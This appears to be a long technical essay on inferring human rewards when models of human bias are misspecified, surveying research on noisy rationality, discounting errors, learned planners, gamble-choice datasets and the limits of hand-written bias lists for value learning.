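The model error is the distance between the model's action probabilities and the true ones, measured by KL divergence and averaged over the situations the person actually encounters. The constant c measures how sharply the fit worsens as the assumed reward moves away from the best one, so the guarantee is weak when people's choices barely depend on the reward. Because the left side is squared, dividing the model error by 100 divides the limit on the reward error by only 10.

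The guarantee is encouraging, but it is less useful as a numerical limit. Hong and colleagues also derived a limit on the model error for a person who discounts the future more steeply than the model assumes. In a task with five actions and a maximum reward of 1, that limit is 800 when the true discount factor is 0.95 and the model assumes 0.99. By comparison, a model that gave every action the person took a probability of one in a million would have an error of only about 14.

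Their experiments were more reassuring than the formula. In three small grids, a simulated person chose between a nearby reward of 1 and a more distant goal of unknown value, with lava on the way and a 30% chance of slipping at each step. Some simulated people underestimated the risk of slipping, and others were shortsighted. In both cases, a small error in the model of the person led to a small error in the inferred value of the goal.

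In a test with human data, ten people played Lunar Lander, a game in which the player steers a spacecraft onto a landing pad, and the system had to infer where the pad was. The players tended to misjudge gravity and crash before they had moved far enough sideways. The researchers trained a program to imitate them and treated it as the true human. They then moved the assumed model in steps from near-perfect play toward this program, and the error in the inferred location shrank. However, every step was certain to bring the model closer to the program, whereas a designer who adds a formula for one bias can't be sure that the model is getting closer to real people.

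### Which errors do no harm?

In *Misspecification in Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, Joar Skalse and Alessandro Abate worked out exactly which errors the standard models tolerate. A model that assumes perfect choices tolerates none, while a noisy-rationality model tolerates any error in β, the rationality parameter, so with unlimited data the reward it infers still ranks all courses of action correctly. That reward also identifies the best course of action if, in every situation, the person takes the best action more often than any other, whatever the cause of their mistakes.

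As a quick first check, designers can ask whether a bias changes which option a person chooses most often. Suppose someone choosing between two plans would pick the one they prefer 80% of the time, but a pull toward the default lowers that to 60%. A noisy-rationality model will still identify the preferred plan. If the pull lowers it to 45%, the model will identify the wrong one.

A bias that passes the check can still be harmful for some purposes. With β = 1, a 60% share implies a reward gap of 0.41 between the plans, while the true gap is 1.39. An assistant using this estimate will still pick the better plan, but it may misjudge whether that plan is worth a higher price, because it underestimates the gap by more than two thirds.

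Errors about discounting can distort the inferred values more. In *Quantifying the Sensitivity of Inverse Reinforcement Learning to Misspecification*, Skalse and Abate (2024) measured the distance between two reward functions on a scale from 0 to 1, where 0 means they rank all courses of action identically. They proved that even a tiny error in the discount factor can lead to a distance of about 0.5, at which the inferred reward is nearly unrelated to the true one. Tiny errors about what the person expects their actions to cause can have the same effect.

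Suppose a model assumes a discount factor of 0.95 per day, and consider a reward function that gives a person a reward of 950 for entering a room and a penalty of 1,000 for leaving it the next day. Discounted by one day, the penalty is worth 950, so the visit has no net value. The model therefore predicts the same behavior with or without these two terms, and it might include them in the reward function it infers. If the true factor is 0.94, the penalty is worth only 940, and every visit appears to be worth 10. An assistant that planned with the inferred rewards and the true factor might keep sending the person to a room they don't care about.

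This seems to contradict the finding by Hong and colleagues that errors from shortsightedness stay in proportion. The results differ mainly because the set of possible rewards differs. In the grids, the only unknown was the value of one goal, so the model could not infer strange rewards that cancel out. Skalse and Abate object that real problems rarely have a single best-fitting reward, and that Hong and colleagues left open how often log-concavity holds. They also object to measuring error by the distance between parameters, since rewards of 0.01 and −0.01 are close but imply opposite choices. Hong and colleagues acknowledge most of these limits.

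A designer can get some of the protection of the simple case by allowing only plausible rewards, such as a few things the person might want from a trip. But this does harm if it excludes what the person really wants.

### Biases as changes to one equation

The theory covers whole classes of errors, but a designer needs to compare particular biases. Chan, Critch and Dragan (2021), in *Human irrationality*, did this by writing each bias as a change to the Bellman equation, which defines the value of a situation as the reward for the best available action plus the discounted value of wherever that action leads:

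$$V(s) = \max_a \sum_{s'} P(s' \mid s, a)\,\big[\,r(s, a, s') + \gamma V(s')\,\big]$$

Here P is the probability that action a leads from situation s to situation s′, r is the immediate reward, and γ is the discount factor. Changing one part at a time gives eight kinds of simulated people:

| Part changed | Bias | What the simulated person does |
|---|---|---|
| Choice of the best action | Boltzmann noise | Picks better actions more often, but not always |
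| Probabilities | Illusion of control | Treats likely outcomes as nearly certain |
| Probabilities | Optimism or pessimism | Overestimates the chance of good or bad outcomes |
| Reward | Prospect bias | Gives losses extra weight and is less sensitive to large amounts |
| Sum of rewards | Extremal bias | Cares about the best moment instead of the total |
| Discount factor | Myopic discounting | Discounts the future too steeply |
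| Number of steps considered | Limited horizon | Ignores everything beyond a few steps |
| Form of discounting | Hyperbolic discounting | Discounts steeply at first and less steeply later |

Chan and colleagues simulated perfectly rational people and people with each bias in 20 random environments with 64 possible reward functions, then inferred the reward using the correct model of each person's behavior. At some strength and with enough data, every bias except prospect bias made inference more accurate than rational behavior did, although the researchers had expected the opposite. Optimism improved accuracy the most. But the researchers picked the best strength for each bias, so the result doesn't show that biases of ordinary human strength improve inference.

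A driving simulation shows why a bias can be informative. The simulated driver had one of four reward functions, which differed in, for example, how much the driver cared about speed. A driver who planned seven steps ahead merged between two cars under all four, so the merge revealed almost nothing about which one the driver had. A driver who planned three or five steps ahead also merged if speed mattered little, but went off the road to overtake if it mattered a lot. The system typically gave the true reward function a probability of about 50% with the three-step driver, 44% with the five-step driver, and 25% with the seven-step driver, which is no better than guessing.

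The benefit depends on knowing the bias. When Chan and colleagues treated all these people as noisily rational, with β fixed at 10, inference became much worse, sometimes worse than ignoring the behavior and keeping the initial guess. In one grid, a shortsighted person walks to a small nearby reward because a larger one is too far away for them to consider. Under a noisy-rationality model, the walk counts as evidence that the distant reward isn't much larger, and more data of this kind increases the probability assigned to that wrong answer.

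However, the model didn't have to be exact. In many cases, assuming the right kind of bias at the wrong strength still gave much better results than assuming noisy rationality. So did assuming the wrong kind of shortsightedness, such as a limited horizon for a person who actually discounted too steeply. Modeling a bias can therefore help even when designers know its direction but not its size, though not always. In the anchoring example, a correction three times too strong was worse than none.

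### Can β absorb the biases a model leaves out?

Fitting the rationality parameter β to each person would be much easier than modeling their biases. In *The Effect of Modeling Human Rationality Level on Learning Rewards*, Ghosal, Zurek and colleagues (2022) tested how well this works. They fitted β to the behavior of simulated people pursuing known rewards, then used that value to infer unknown rewards. They compared the results with those from a fixed β of 1 and from a perfect model of the bias.

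Fitting β helped with myopia and extremal bias but not with optimism, where errors grew as the bias became stronger. Even where it helped, the results often fell far short of the perfect model's.

β failed for optimism because the best value changed from one reward function to another, so a value fitted on one task was wrong for the next. When optimism or pessimism was extreme, no reward function made noisy rationality fit the behavior well. Extreme myopia caused a different problem. The fitted β carried over and the model predicted behavior accurately, but nearly every reward function fitted equally well. A designer therefore can't conclude from a good fit that β has absorbed the bias.

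Ghosal and colleagues also found that setting β too high is much worse than setting it too low. Suppose a person mistakenly picks an option worth 1 less to them than the alternative. Under their true reward function, that choice has a probability of 27% if β is 1 but only 0.7% if β is 5, so a single mistake counts about 40 times as heavily against the true reward function at the higher setting. The proof that a wrong β does no harm assumes unlimited data, but these experiments gave the system only five pieces of feedback at a time.

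The researchers repeated the test with seven people, who moved around a grid with slippery controls and also compared pairs of routes. A fitted β improved inference from the routes people steered themselves but made little difference for the comparisons, which people answered almost perfectly. The improvement was especially large when the system could choose which kind of feedback to collect, because a fitted β made it rely less on the steering.

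Horter and colleagues simulated a case that no single β can describe, in which people usually choose the option they want less. They trained a language model on comparisons in which three out of four labels favored a biased answer. When they fixed β at any of four values, the trained model gave the unbiased answer only about 1.7% of the time, down from 42.4% before training. When they instead lowered β for comparisons that a judging model flagged as suspect, the trained model gave the unbiased answer 67.6% of the time.

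The results depended on how well the judge detected each bias. The method raised the share of unbiased answers by over 80 percentage points for the 21 biases that the judge detected with more than 85% accuracy, but by at most one point for the four that it detected less than 55% of the time. Lowering β is therefore a simple substitute for a formula if something else can detect the bias, though it loses the kind of information that the correct models got from shortsighted drivers.

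### What happens with real people?

Chan and colleagues used simulations because nobody can assign a person a bias or look up their true reward function. Each simulated person had one bias and followed its formula exactly, whereas real people have several biases at once, including some that no one has described. Adding one correct formula to a model therefore probably helps less with real people than it did in the simulations.

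Researchers can avoid part of the problem by giving people a reward function and checking whether the system recovers it. Knox, Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues (2022), in *Models of human preference for learning reward functions*, taught people a game with known rewards, then showed them pairs of short clips and asked which clip in each pair they preferred. Most systems that learn from such comparisons assume that people prefer the clip that collects more reward. Knox and colleagues instead assumed that people prefer the clip with better decisions, measured by how far each clip falls short of the best possible play.

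The two assumptions can lead to opposite predictions. In one clip, a car speeds toward a wall but hasn't hit it yet, and in another, a car scrapes the wall while escaping a crash. The usual model predicts that people will prefer the first clip because it contains no penalty. Knox and colleagues' model predicted people's choices better, and the reward functions inferred with it led to behavior closer to what the game's true rewards called for.

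A model that gets wrong whether people are judging decisions or outcomes will misread even a perfectly rational person. Judging decisions isn't an error, so it wouldn't appear in a catalog of biases. Beliefs about an agent's ability are another influence of this kind. In *A Descriptive and Normative Theory of Human Beliefs in RLHF*, Dandekar, Deshmukh and colleagues (2025) found that changing these beliefs significantly changed people's preferences between two paths. Someone might prefer that an expert driver take the short road along a cliff and that a clumsy one take the long way around. A model that leaves out this belief could wrongly infer from the second choice that the person likes the longer road for its own sake. Designers should check what question people think they are answering before adding biases to a model.

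Experiments that assign rewards can reveal errors of planning and belief, but they are much less suited to studying temptation or loss aversion, which depend on what people themselves want. For example, a person who earns points for reaching a blue square isn't tempted by a donut store on the way and has no money to lose.

### Ranking the candidates

A designer can still estimate which biases are worth including. Suppose that a bias shifts the inferred value of an option by μ on average, and that the shift varies between people with a standard deviation of σ. If the model leaves the bias out, the average squared error is μ² + σ². If it subtracts an estimate of the average shift, and that estimate is typically off by τ, the error is τ² + σ². The σ² cancels, so if the bias affects a share f of the choices the system observes, including it reduces the average squared error by

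$$\text{gain} = f\,(\mu^2 - \tau^2)$$

A bias is worth including when its average effect is larger than the uncertainty about that average, and when it comes up often enough to justify the cost of modeling it. Here are three invented candidates, measured in units where the typical gap between two options is 1:

| Bias | Share of choices (f) | Average shift (μ) | Uncertainty (τ) | Gain |
|---|---|---|---|---|
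| Pull toward the default | 40% | 0.5 | 0.2 | 0.084 |
| Anchoring on a displayed price | 5% | 1.0 | 0.5 | 0.038 |
| Framing of the description | 50% | 0.2 | 0.3 | −0.025 |

Anchoring has the largest effect when it occurs, but it ranks second because it occurs rarely. Framing affects half of all choices, but the designer knows too little about the size of its effect for a correction to help. τ should cover the uncertainty about these people in this setting. That uncertainty is usually far greater than the margin of error in a published study.

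The published effect may not be a bias. *Bias or Optimality?* (2025) simulated an agent that learned from experience exactly as probability theory prescribes, then fitted its choices with a learning model that psychologists commonly use. The fitted model showed a positivity bias and a confirmation bias, which psychologists have also reported in people, although the agent had neither. A designer who builds in those biases might therefore be correcting for errors that people don't make.

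Differences between people don't reduce the average gain from a correction, but the correction will make the estimates worse for some people. Measuring each person's bias can recover part of the loss. A measure with reliability ρ adds at least ρσ² to the amount in parentheses. With σ = 0.5 and ρ = 0.2, ρσ² is 0.05, a modest addition to the 0.21 for the default.

The gains also can't be summed, because two biases may push the same choices in the same direction. A designer should add the best candidate first and then recalculate the gains from the rest.

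Whether a more accurate model of a bias helps depends on what the system will do with its estimates. *When and Why Hyperbolic Discounting Matters for Reinforcement Learning Interventions* (Moore, Nofshin and colleagues, 2025) simulated an app that decides when to nudge hyperbolic discounters toward a distant goal, such as keeping up with physical therapy. When the app had to learn how its users' environment worked as it went along, a model with a well-chosen exponential discount factor outperformed the correct hyperbolic one, even if the app knew each person's exact discount rate.

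The hyperbolic model predicted people's values more accurately but missed more of the nudges they needed. Moore and colleagues had chosen the exponential factor to avoid missed nudges, accepting some unnecessary ones, so part of the exponential model's advantage probably came from that choice. The app also only had to predict when someone would give up. A system that must infer how much Alice cares about the paper she put off for eight days still needs the hyperbolic curve.

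For biases that do more than shift a value up or down, a designer can use simulation to estimate how much modeling the bias helps. The program draws a reward function and a bias strength from plausible ranges, generates behavior in the intended task, and infers the reward with and without the bias in the model. After many repetitions, the designer compares the average losses from acting on the two estimates. Giving the simulated people a few other biases that neither model includes makes the test harder and more realistic, since a bias formula that helps only when the rest of the model is correct is unlikely to help with real users.

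## Can biases be learned from data instead of listed by hand?

A system can learn some biases from data, but the methods that work best still start from a human-designed theory of how people choose. Flexible models now predict choices between gambles better than the standard formulas. This accuracy is of limited help with reward inference, because a model that predicts behavior well can still misclassify a person's errors as their values.

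### Learning the planner itself

In the best-known attempt to learn biases for reward inference, Shah and colleagues (2019) replaced the designer's formulas with a neural network that took a map and a reward function and returned the probability of each action. Its layers imitated a standard planning method, which calculates each square's value from the values of its neighbors, but training could change the network's weights. In principle, the network could learn to plan shortsightedly, overconfidently, or with a bias nobody has named.

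The researchers can hold the rewards fixed and adjust the planner until it reproduces the behavior, or hold the planner fixed and use the same training method to adjust the rewards. Adjusting both at once from scratch doesn't work, because someone who walks straight to the square they like most looks exactly like someone who hates that square and plans as badly as possible.

Shah and colleagues tried two ways around this. One method learned the planner from tasks with known rewards, then used it to infer the unknown ones. The other had no known rewards and assumed instead that people are close to optimal. It started with a network trained to imitate perfect planners, then adjusted the planner and the rewards together. Both methods assumed that a person plans the same way across similar tasks.

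Simulated agents stood in for people. They moved on 14-by-14 grids where seven squares carried rewards or penalties, and any step could take them somewhere they didn't intend to go. One agent was unbiased, and the other five had one bias each: naive hyperbolic discounting, sophisticated hyperbolic discounting, shortsightedness, overconfidence about where a step would lead, or underconfidence about it. Each of these six also had a noisy version, making twelve agents in total.

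Every method got 8,000 demonstrations, each showing what the agent would do from every square. That is far more than a system could observe about a real person. The first method also got the rewards for 7,000 of the demonstrations. To score a method, the researchers had a perfect planner pursue the inferred rewards and measured how much of the best possible true reward it collected.

| Method | Average score |
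|---|---|
| Learn the planner, with some known rewards | 89.5% |
| Learn the planner, starting from perfect planning | 86.4% |
| Assume noisy rationality | 79.7% |
| Assume perfect planning | 67.0% |
| Learn the planner with no starting assumption | 2.6% |

Learning the planner worked better than assuming either a perfect or a noisily rational one, but the researchers had deliberately weakened both assumptions. To make the comparison even, they implemented each assumption with the same kind of neural network, trained to imitate a perfect or noisily rational planner, so every method shared the network's inaccuracies. For the unbiased agent, an exact planner scored 98.1% and the learned ones about 87%. Using a network instead of an exact planner therefore lowered the score by about 11 points, while learning the biases raised it by 7 to 10 points over assuming noisy rationality.

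The results for individual agents are even less favorable to learning. The exact planner, which assumed that people have no biases, still beat the better of the two learned planners by about 5 to 11 points for every biased agent that made no random errors. But it did very badly when agents were noisy, scoring 8.7% for the noisy unbiased agent, compared with about 91% for the learned planners. Its average over all twelve agents was 71.9%. In these grids, ignoring noise could do far more damage than ignoring a bias.

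A fairer comparison would have been with an exact planner that allowed for noise. Shah told Daniel Filan in a 2020 podcast interview that noisy rationality would have done better without the neural network. The experiment therefore doesn't show that learning biases beats the standard model as designers would use it. Shah also said that a good score depended mostly on finding the square with the highest reward. A bias that changes the route but not the destination would have little effect on the score, though it could matter a great deal to someone who cares about the route.

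The study also shows that choosing the method with the best predictions can leave a designer with useless rewards. On new grids, the planner learned with no starting assumption predicted 72% of the unbiased agent's moves, more than any other method, but its inferred rewards were nearly worthless. The exact planner inferred the best rewards but predicted only 26% of moves, compared with 20% for guessing among the five possible moves. High accuracy is hard for any method to reach because several moves are often equally good.

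Shah and colleagues concluded that, for the foreseeable future, designers need a middle ground between learning everything from data and relying on known biases, and their results support this. A hand-written formula may be wrong, even though it can be computed exactly. A network can adapt to a new bias, but it only approximates planning.

By the time of the interview, Shah had become less interested in learning biases. He mostly agreed with Filan that noisy rationality is a reasonable default, though he expected it to lead to wrong inferences when people make systematic mistakes. He also thought that an assistant would learn what people want mainly by asking, reading and checking its plans with them, and only to a small extent by watching what they do.

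Knowing the reward function helped less than Shah had expected, and it would be hard to know for real people. Filan suggested paying people in lottery tickets. Two tickets double the chance of winning, so they should be worth exactly twice as much as one, and the experimenter would know the reward function. But this is true only of people who don't distort probabilities. Someone who overweights small chances will value two tickets less than twice as much as one, so using this method would mean assuming that people don't have one of the best-supported biases it was supposed to learn.

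### Learning from thousands of gambles

The biggest change since 2019 is the amount of data on real people. Until then, the largest collection of choices between gambles covered fewer than 300 problems, too few to train a neural network from scratch. *Cognitive Model Priors for Predicting Human Decisions* (2019) got around the shortage by using a psychological theory to simulate many choices, then training the network first on those and afterwards on real people's choices. *Predicting Human Choice Between Textually Described Lotteries* (2025) tried the same approach with language models, using 20,000 simulated choices.

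In *Using large-scale experiments and machine learning to discover theories of human decision-making*, Peterson, Bourgin and colleagues (2021) collected new data instead. They recruited people online and analyzed their choices in 9,831 problems, each a choice between two gambles with stated odds. Then they trained a series of neural networks, each less constrained than the last, and checked how often each predicted the gamble most people chose.

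The most restricted of these networks could learn only how much people value each amount of money. It predicted the majority choice in 81.4% of new problems. A second network could also learn how people weight probabilities, as in prospect theory, and reached 82.3%. The least restricted network could let the value of one gamble depend on what the other gamble offered, and it reached 84.8%.

The first two networks learned both of the main biases in prospect theory without having them built in. They learned that extra money matters less as amounts grow, that losses and gains count differently, and that people overweight unlikely outcomes. But the overweighting was much smaller than the textbook formula implies, probably in part because the classic studies used problems chosen to bring it out. Probability weighting also improved accuracy by less than one percentage point. The largest improvement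 in prediction came from comparisons between the two gambles, which prospect theory leaves out.

Peterson and colleagues then built a simpler model that did almost as well, at 84.2%. It had two functions for valuing money and two for weighting probabilities, and a network set the blend for each problem. After training, one of the value functions showed loss aversion and the other treated gains and losses symmetrically. One weighting function exaggerated small probabilities and the other left them unchanged. The blend of value functions depended mostly on the best and worst outcomes and on how much the outcomes varied.

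A model of these choices should therefore include both loss aversion and probability weighting, but should not apply either all the time. This fits the earlier evidence that a person's apparent loss aversion depends on the surrounding options. It is inconvenient for a designer, because the rule for when to apply each bias is encoded in a neural network trained only on gambles.

In *Large language models accurately identify decision reasons in verbal reports*, Fuławka, Hertwig and Wulff (2026) found similar evidence by using language models to pick out the reasons in people's written explanations of their choices. The choices implied by those reasons matched the real ones 95% of the time. The reasons varied more between problems than between people. This is compatible with the wide spread in individual measures of loss aversion, because people could still give different weights to the same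 reason. The results suggest that a system can learn something about how a person chose by asking them, which takes much less effort than collecting thousands of choices.

### When the data come from inattentive people

A network learns whatever is in its data, including features of the experiment unrelated to how people usually choose. Thomas, Straub and colleagues (2024), in *Modelling dataset bias in machine-learned theories of economic decision-making*, compared Peterson and colleagues' online data with choices from an earlier laboratory study. A network fitted to the laboratory choices made errors about five times as large on the online ones. Networks trained on the online data also did worse on the laboratory choices, even though the online data covered far more problems.

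Laboratory and online participants differed most when one gamble dominated the other, meaning that it offered at least as good a chance of reaching any given amount. For nearly all such problems, between 84% and 100% of laboratory participants picked the dominant gamble. Online, the range was 62% to 97%.

Thomas and colleagues suspected that the online participants were simply choosing more randomly. They adjusted the laboratory network by assuming that 28% of the online participants were guessing, while the rest chose as people in the laboratory did but with extra noise. Under these assumptions, if 95% of people would choose a gamble in the laboratory, about 76% would choose it online. The adjustment has only two parameters but closed more than half of the gap between the two networks' errors on the online data.

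This weakens one part of Peterson and colleagues' model, which gives the dominant gamble a fixed probability learned from the online data. That number probably reflects inattention as much as how people value gambles. If a designer used the model as a planner for people making choices they care about, it would assume too many mistakes. A hand-written list has the same weakness when its parameters come from careless participants, but those parameters are at least easy to find and change.

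### Does theory still add accuracy?

Theory still improves predictions, even when a model has thousands of choice problems to learn from. The best evidence comes from *Predicting human decisions with behavioural theories and machine learning* (Plonsky, Apel and colleagues, 2025), which combined a psychological theory with a machine-learning algorithm. The combination predicted choices more accurately than both neural networks trained on extensive data and dozens of existing behavioral models.

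The theory is called BEAST, for "best estimate and sampling tools". It assumes that people estimate the average payoff of each option and also imagine a few ways things could turn out, so they are sensitive to the chance of regretting a choice as well as to the average payoff. BEAST grew out of research on how people learn from feedback, whereas prospect theory began as an account of departures from rational choice.

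Its strongest test was an open competition, which Plonsky, Apel and colleagues (2019) described in an early version of the paper. Entrants were given people's choices in 210 problems and predicted the choices in 60 new ones. The organizers expressed each model's accuracy as a number of people. A model that scores 10 predicts a new person's behavior about as well as the average choice of 10 other people does.

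The winning entry, which combined BEAST with machine learning, scored 23.7. A version of BEAST without machine learning came second with 22.7. The only one of the twenty entries that used no behavioral theory came 16th with 15.2.

The winning algorithm received a short list of behavioral tendencies along with BEAST's prediction for each problem, which combines those tendencies into a single number. When the researchers removed either input, the algorithm's predictions got worse, sometimes much worse. With only 210 problems to learn from, it needed information about how the tendencies fit together as well as what they were.

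When Plonsky and colleagues trained the algorithm on Peterson and colleagues' much larger data set, it could learn how the tendencies combine. Removing BEAST's prediction then made hardly any difference, but removing the list of tendencies still made the predictions significantly worse. More data can therefore replace a theory of how biases combine sooner than it can replace the list of biases, at least for choices between gambles.

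It is much less clear which theory deserves the place. BEAST did better on the competition problems that stated the odds and gave no feedback, scoring about 15 against about 7 for the better version of prospect theory. The order was reversed in a third collection of data, which combined 15 sets of experiments on simple gambles with at most two outcomes. There, BEAST captured only 36% of the variation that a perfect model could predict, while a version of prospect theory captured 93.8%.

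Plonsky and colleagues attribute the reversal to BEAST's assumption that people care a lot about average payoffs. In many of the simple-gamble experiments, people hardly cared about them. A designer who chose a theory for its success in either the competition or these gambles would have chosen badly for the other.

The combined model did well on both, reaching 94.8% on the simple gambles. BEAST's predictions for those gambles were badly off but still ranked the problems in roughly the right order, so the algorithm could correct them. A theory with the wrong parameters can still be a useful starting point if it gets the general pattern right and the designer has enough local data to adjust it.

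The combination also predicted choices in new experiments. When trained on 14 of the 15 sets, it captured 85% of the predictable variation in the one left out. Some gambles appeared in several experiments, so Plonsky and colleagues could compare the model's predictions with predictions based on what other participants had chosen in the same gamble. The model's error was 10% lower, and none of the purely behavioral models did better than the observed choices. Random forests trained without behavioral theory had transferred unreliably in earlier work, so the theory probably helps the combination transfer.

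The pattern extends to some degree beyond gambles. *Capturing the complexity of human strategic decision making* (2025) used more than 90,000 decisions from over 2,400 two-player games, and its neural network predicted them better than the leading theories of strategic behavior. The researchers then modified the network to make it interpretable and, like Peterson and colleagues, used the flexible model to find out what the theories were missing.

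In all these experiments the payoffs were on the screen, so the models had to learn only how people respond to known amounts. A reward learner can't use these models ready-made as its planner, because its task is to work out payoffs it doesn't know, such as those of two holidays it watches someone choose between.

### A language model trained to behave like people

Binz, Akata and colleagues (2024) took the data-driven approach furthest in *Centaur*. They further trained Llama 3.1 70B, a general-purpose language model, on Psych-101, a large collection of psychology experiments. The resulting model, Centaur, predicts what participants will do across many kinds of task, including category learning and long sequences of decisions. Smaller models and models without the extra training did so less consistently.

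Binz and colleagues consider Centaur a candidate for a unified theory of cognition, partly because its internal activity grew more similar to human patterns during training. *Taming the Centaur(s) with LAPITHS* (2026) acknowledges that the model predicts behavior well but raises theoretical concerns about it. The issue is whether a system that reproduces people's choices must also work the way people do.

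If Centaur gets the right answers through a different process from the one people use, it may fail in situations unlike its training experiments, and nobody could tell in advance which ones. A designer can at least see what a formula such as hyperbolic discounting assumes about a longer delay or a larger reward.

Centaur also doesn't show which biases to include, since it has no parameter for loss aversion or anchoring. Researchers could measure its biases as they would a person's, for example by offering it bets on coin flips and calculating a λ. But the estimate would largely reflect the experiments in Centaur's training data. If those experiments mostly used students and small stakes, the estimate would mostly describe how students choose when little is at stake.

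Centaur also isn't a full planner, because it takes a description of a task and has no separate input for what the person wants. A designer could do a form of reward inference by adding candidate wants to the description, such as "this person cares most about quiet", and checking which one makes the observed choices most likely. But accurate predictions of laboratory choices don't establish that Centaur, given such a description, would choose as real people with those wants do.

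### Language models as detectors of bias

A language model can also be used to find biased judgments without modeling how people make them. Horter and colleagues took this approach in their work on lowering β for suspect comparisons. Their judge, a language model, compares the two answers in both orders and estimates the probability D that the person's chosen answer reflects a bias. A formula then turns D into a value of β for that one comparison:

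$$\beta = \frac{1}{1 + e^{-k(\theta - D)}}$$

Here θ is the threshold at which the system starts to discount a label, and k sets how abruptly it does so. In the main experiment θ was 0.4 and k was 30, which makes the formula close to an on-off switch. A label with a D of 0.3 gets a β of about 0.95, and one with a D of 0.5 gets about 0.05. At the start of training, three labels with a D of 0.5 together have about a seventh of the influence of one label with a D of 0.3, so the method can recover the unbiased answer even when biased labels outnumber unbiased ones three to one.

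In the main test, which covered 29 biases, training with the adjusted β raised the share of unbiased answers from 42.4% to 67.6%. But it did almost no better than a fixed β for the biases the judge couldn't recognize.

The judge has to consider both the question and the answer the person chose. In a smaller test with eight biases, Horter and colleagues tried lowering β whenever a question seemed likely to provoke a bias, whatever the person had answered. The trained model then gave the unbiased answer 9% of the time, no better than with a fixed β. It did so 55% of the time when β depended on the chosen answer. Unbiased answers to questions that tend to provoke a bias are especially useful evidence, and the first rule discounts them.

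These results provide little evidence of how well the method would work on real feedback, because the biased labels were simulated. Horter and colleagues took test questions with a known unbiased answer and a known biased one, and marked the biased one as preferred most of the time. Real annotators make less regular mistakes, and they often compare answers when there is no correct choice. The tests showed that a model can learn to give the unbiased answer despite bad labels, but they didn't measure whether it had learned what any person wanted.

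#### Why the judge still needs a catalog

The method still depends on a list of biases in several places, even though it has no formula for any of them. The 29 biases came from a data set whose creators chose them in advance and wrote questions to provoke each one, so the test provides no evidence about biases that no one has cataloged. If annotators had such a bias, the judge would probably miss it, and their labels would get close to full weight.

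For some biases, the judge also tended to flag the unbiased answer as the biased one. Horter and colleagues corrected this by giving the system 20 labeled examples of each bias and reversing the judge's verdict where necessary. They could do this only because they knew which bias each question was testing, and ordinary feedback doesn't include that information. Better models may need less of this correction. On the smaller test, a stronger judge was right 98% of the time and needed none.

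A language model that identified biases exactly as the psychological literature describes them would still repeat that literature's mistakes. Horter and colleagues expect language models to recognize biases because descriptions of them are part of the training data. Those descriptions include effects that failed to replicate and effects that may not be errors at all. Suppose an annotator prefers a cautious travel plan because they really do hate losing money. A language model judge trained on descriptions of loss aversion may flag the choice as biased, and the system will then largely ignore a sincere preference. A designer could find and remove the loss aversion term in a hand-written list, but the same assumption is hard to find inside the judge.

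Horter and colleagues recognize that overriding people's stated preferences risks being paternalistic, and say they reinterpret choices only where long-running psychological experiments have shown that people choose less rationally. This limit is reasonable, but someone still has to decide which experiments to believe. A designer who uses a judge should therefore tell it which biases to look for, leave out the doubtful ones, and measure its accuracy on each before letting it change any labels.

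## Can a hand-written list of biases scale to learning human values?

A hand-written list of biases probably can't scale to learning human values in general, because it would have to cover every important systematic mistake people make wherever the system acts. It can work in narrow domains, where we can recognize mistakes using something other than the choices themselves. Learning the biases from data doesn't remove the difficulty, because no amount of behavioral data can show which choices are mistakes unless someone decides what counts as one.

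### The argument against lists

In a 2015 essay, the AI alignment researcher Paul Christiano described a deliberately easy version of the problem. Suppose we had unlimited computing power and a complete table of what a person would do after any sequence of observations. Christiano considered it a wide open problem to find any reasonable approximation to what the person wants, even under these assumptions. Small samples and slow algorithms would no longer be obstacles, but we would still have to infer what the person wants from what they do.

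Applied to lists of biases, this reasoning becomes an argument with four premises:

1. A system that should decide better than people must know which parts of their behavior are mistakes.
2. Nobody can list all the mistakes.
3. If a mistake is missing from the list, the system will treat it as something the person values.
4. Improving the model's predictions won't reveal the error.

If all four are true, a capable system will pursue some of people's mistakes on their behalf, more effectively than they could.

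A system needs a model of people's mistakes if it is meant to improve on their decisions. If it copies a perfect model of someone, it will do exactly what they would have done. Christiano calls the model of human error "the main affair" because it determines what the system should do differently. This is a little too strong, since a system can also improve on people by having better information or by avoiding their random errors, which a noisy-rationality model is enough to correct. But such a model can't correct systematic mistakes, such as those of a smoker who keeps failing to quit.

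Almost certainly, nobody can list every mistake people make. Choices between gambles are among the most studied in psychology, yet researchers using a neural network still found that comparisons between the options matter in ways that prospect theory leaves out. Zhi-Xuan, Carroll and colleagues (2024), in *Beyond Preferences in AI Alignment*, object that any list depends on what psychologists happen to know when designers write it. Naming the biases isn't enough either. Armstrong and Mindermann (2017), in *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents*, point out that a model has to specify how strong anchoring is, why it seems stronger for chocolate than for wine, and how much it affects a particular person. Christiano doubted that describing all human imperfections would be any easier than writing a complete model of human behavior.

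However, a list of biases may not have to be complete to be useful. Designers can leave out a bias that never changes what the system would do, and under some conditions a nearly correct human model limits the error in the inferred reward. But designers need some way to tell that the model is nearly correct, and this gets harder as the system takes on more kinds of decisions.

A model may treat a mistake missing from its list as extra noise, or attribute it to a listed bias, rather than infer a false value. The main danger is a mistake that makes people regularly choose the option they want less. A cautious designer could add a catch-all explanation, "some unlisted mistake", and give it a probability of 10% for the smoker, leaving 90% for "wants to smoke". If both explanations predict the same behavior, no amount of data on the smoker's behavior can correct the designer's 10%. The catch-all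 is still useful because it gives the system a reason to ask the smoker before ordering more cigarettes.

### Where does a domain stop being narrow?

Christiano conceded that simple error models work in narrow domains, where people behave approximately rationally. His example was driving from one point to another, which he contrasted with designing a city, running a company or setting good policies.

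Google Maps has inferred travelers' preferences at large scale with a simple error model and no list of biases. *Massively Scalable Inverse Reinforcement Learning in Google Maps* (2023) describes the system, which covered a network of about 200 million road segments. According to *Dynamic Discrete Choice and Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, it had 360 million parameters and learned from 110 million trips, making it the largest published real-world application of inverse reinforcement learning. Its planner chose the next stretch of road with some randomness and then followed the best remaining route. Routes based on the inferred preferences exactly matched drivers' routes in about 50% of trips worldwide, compared with 43% for a hand-designed rule based on travel time and penalties.

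A domain can therefore be very large and still be narrow in Christiano's sense. But the researchers measured success by how often the system matched the routes people took. If many drivers stay on a familiar highway when a side road would suit them better, recommending the highway raises the score. The result is good evidence that a noise model can imitate drivers, but weaker evidence that it has inferred what they want.

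A better boundary than size comes from *Preference purification and the inner rational agent* (Infante, Lecouteux and Sugden, 2016). The three economists are otherwise skeptical of correcting people's choices, but they accept that some choices are plain mistakes. When energy suppliers sell the same product under complicated tariffs, customers often fail to choose the cheapest one, and it is reasonable to assume that they would rather pay less. The final prices rank the tariffs regardless of what the customer thinks, but there is no similar ranking for an apple and a Mars bar.

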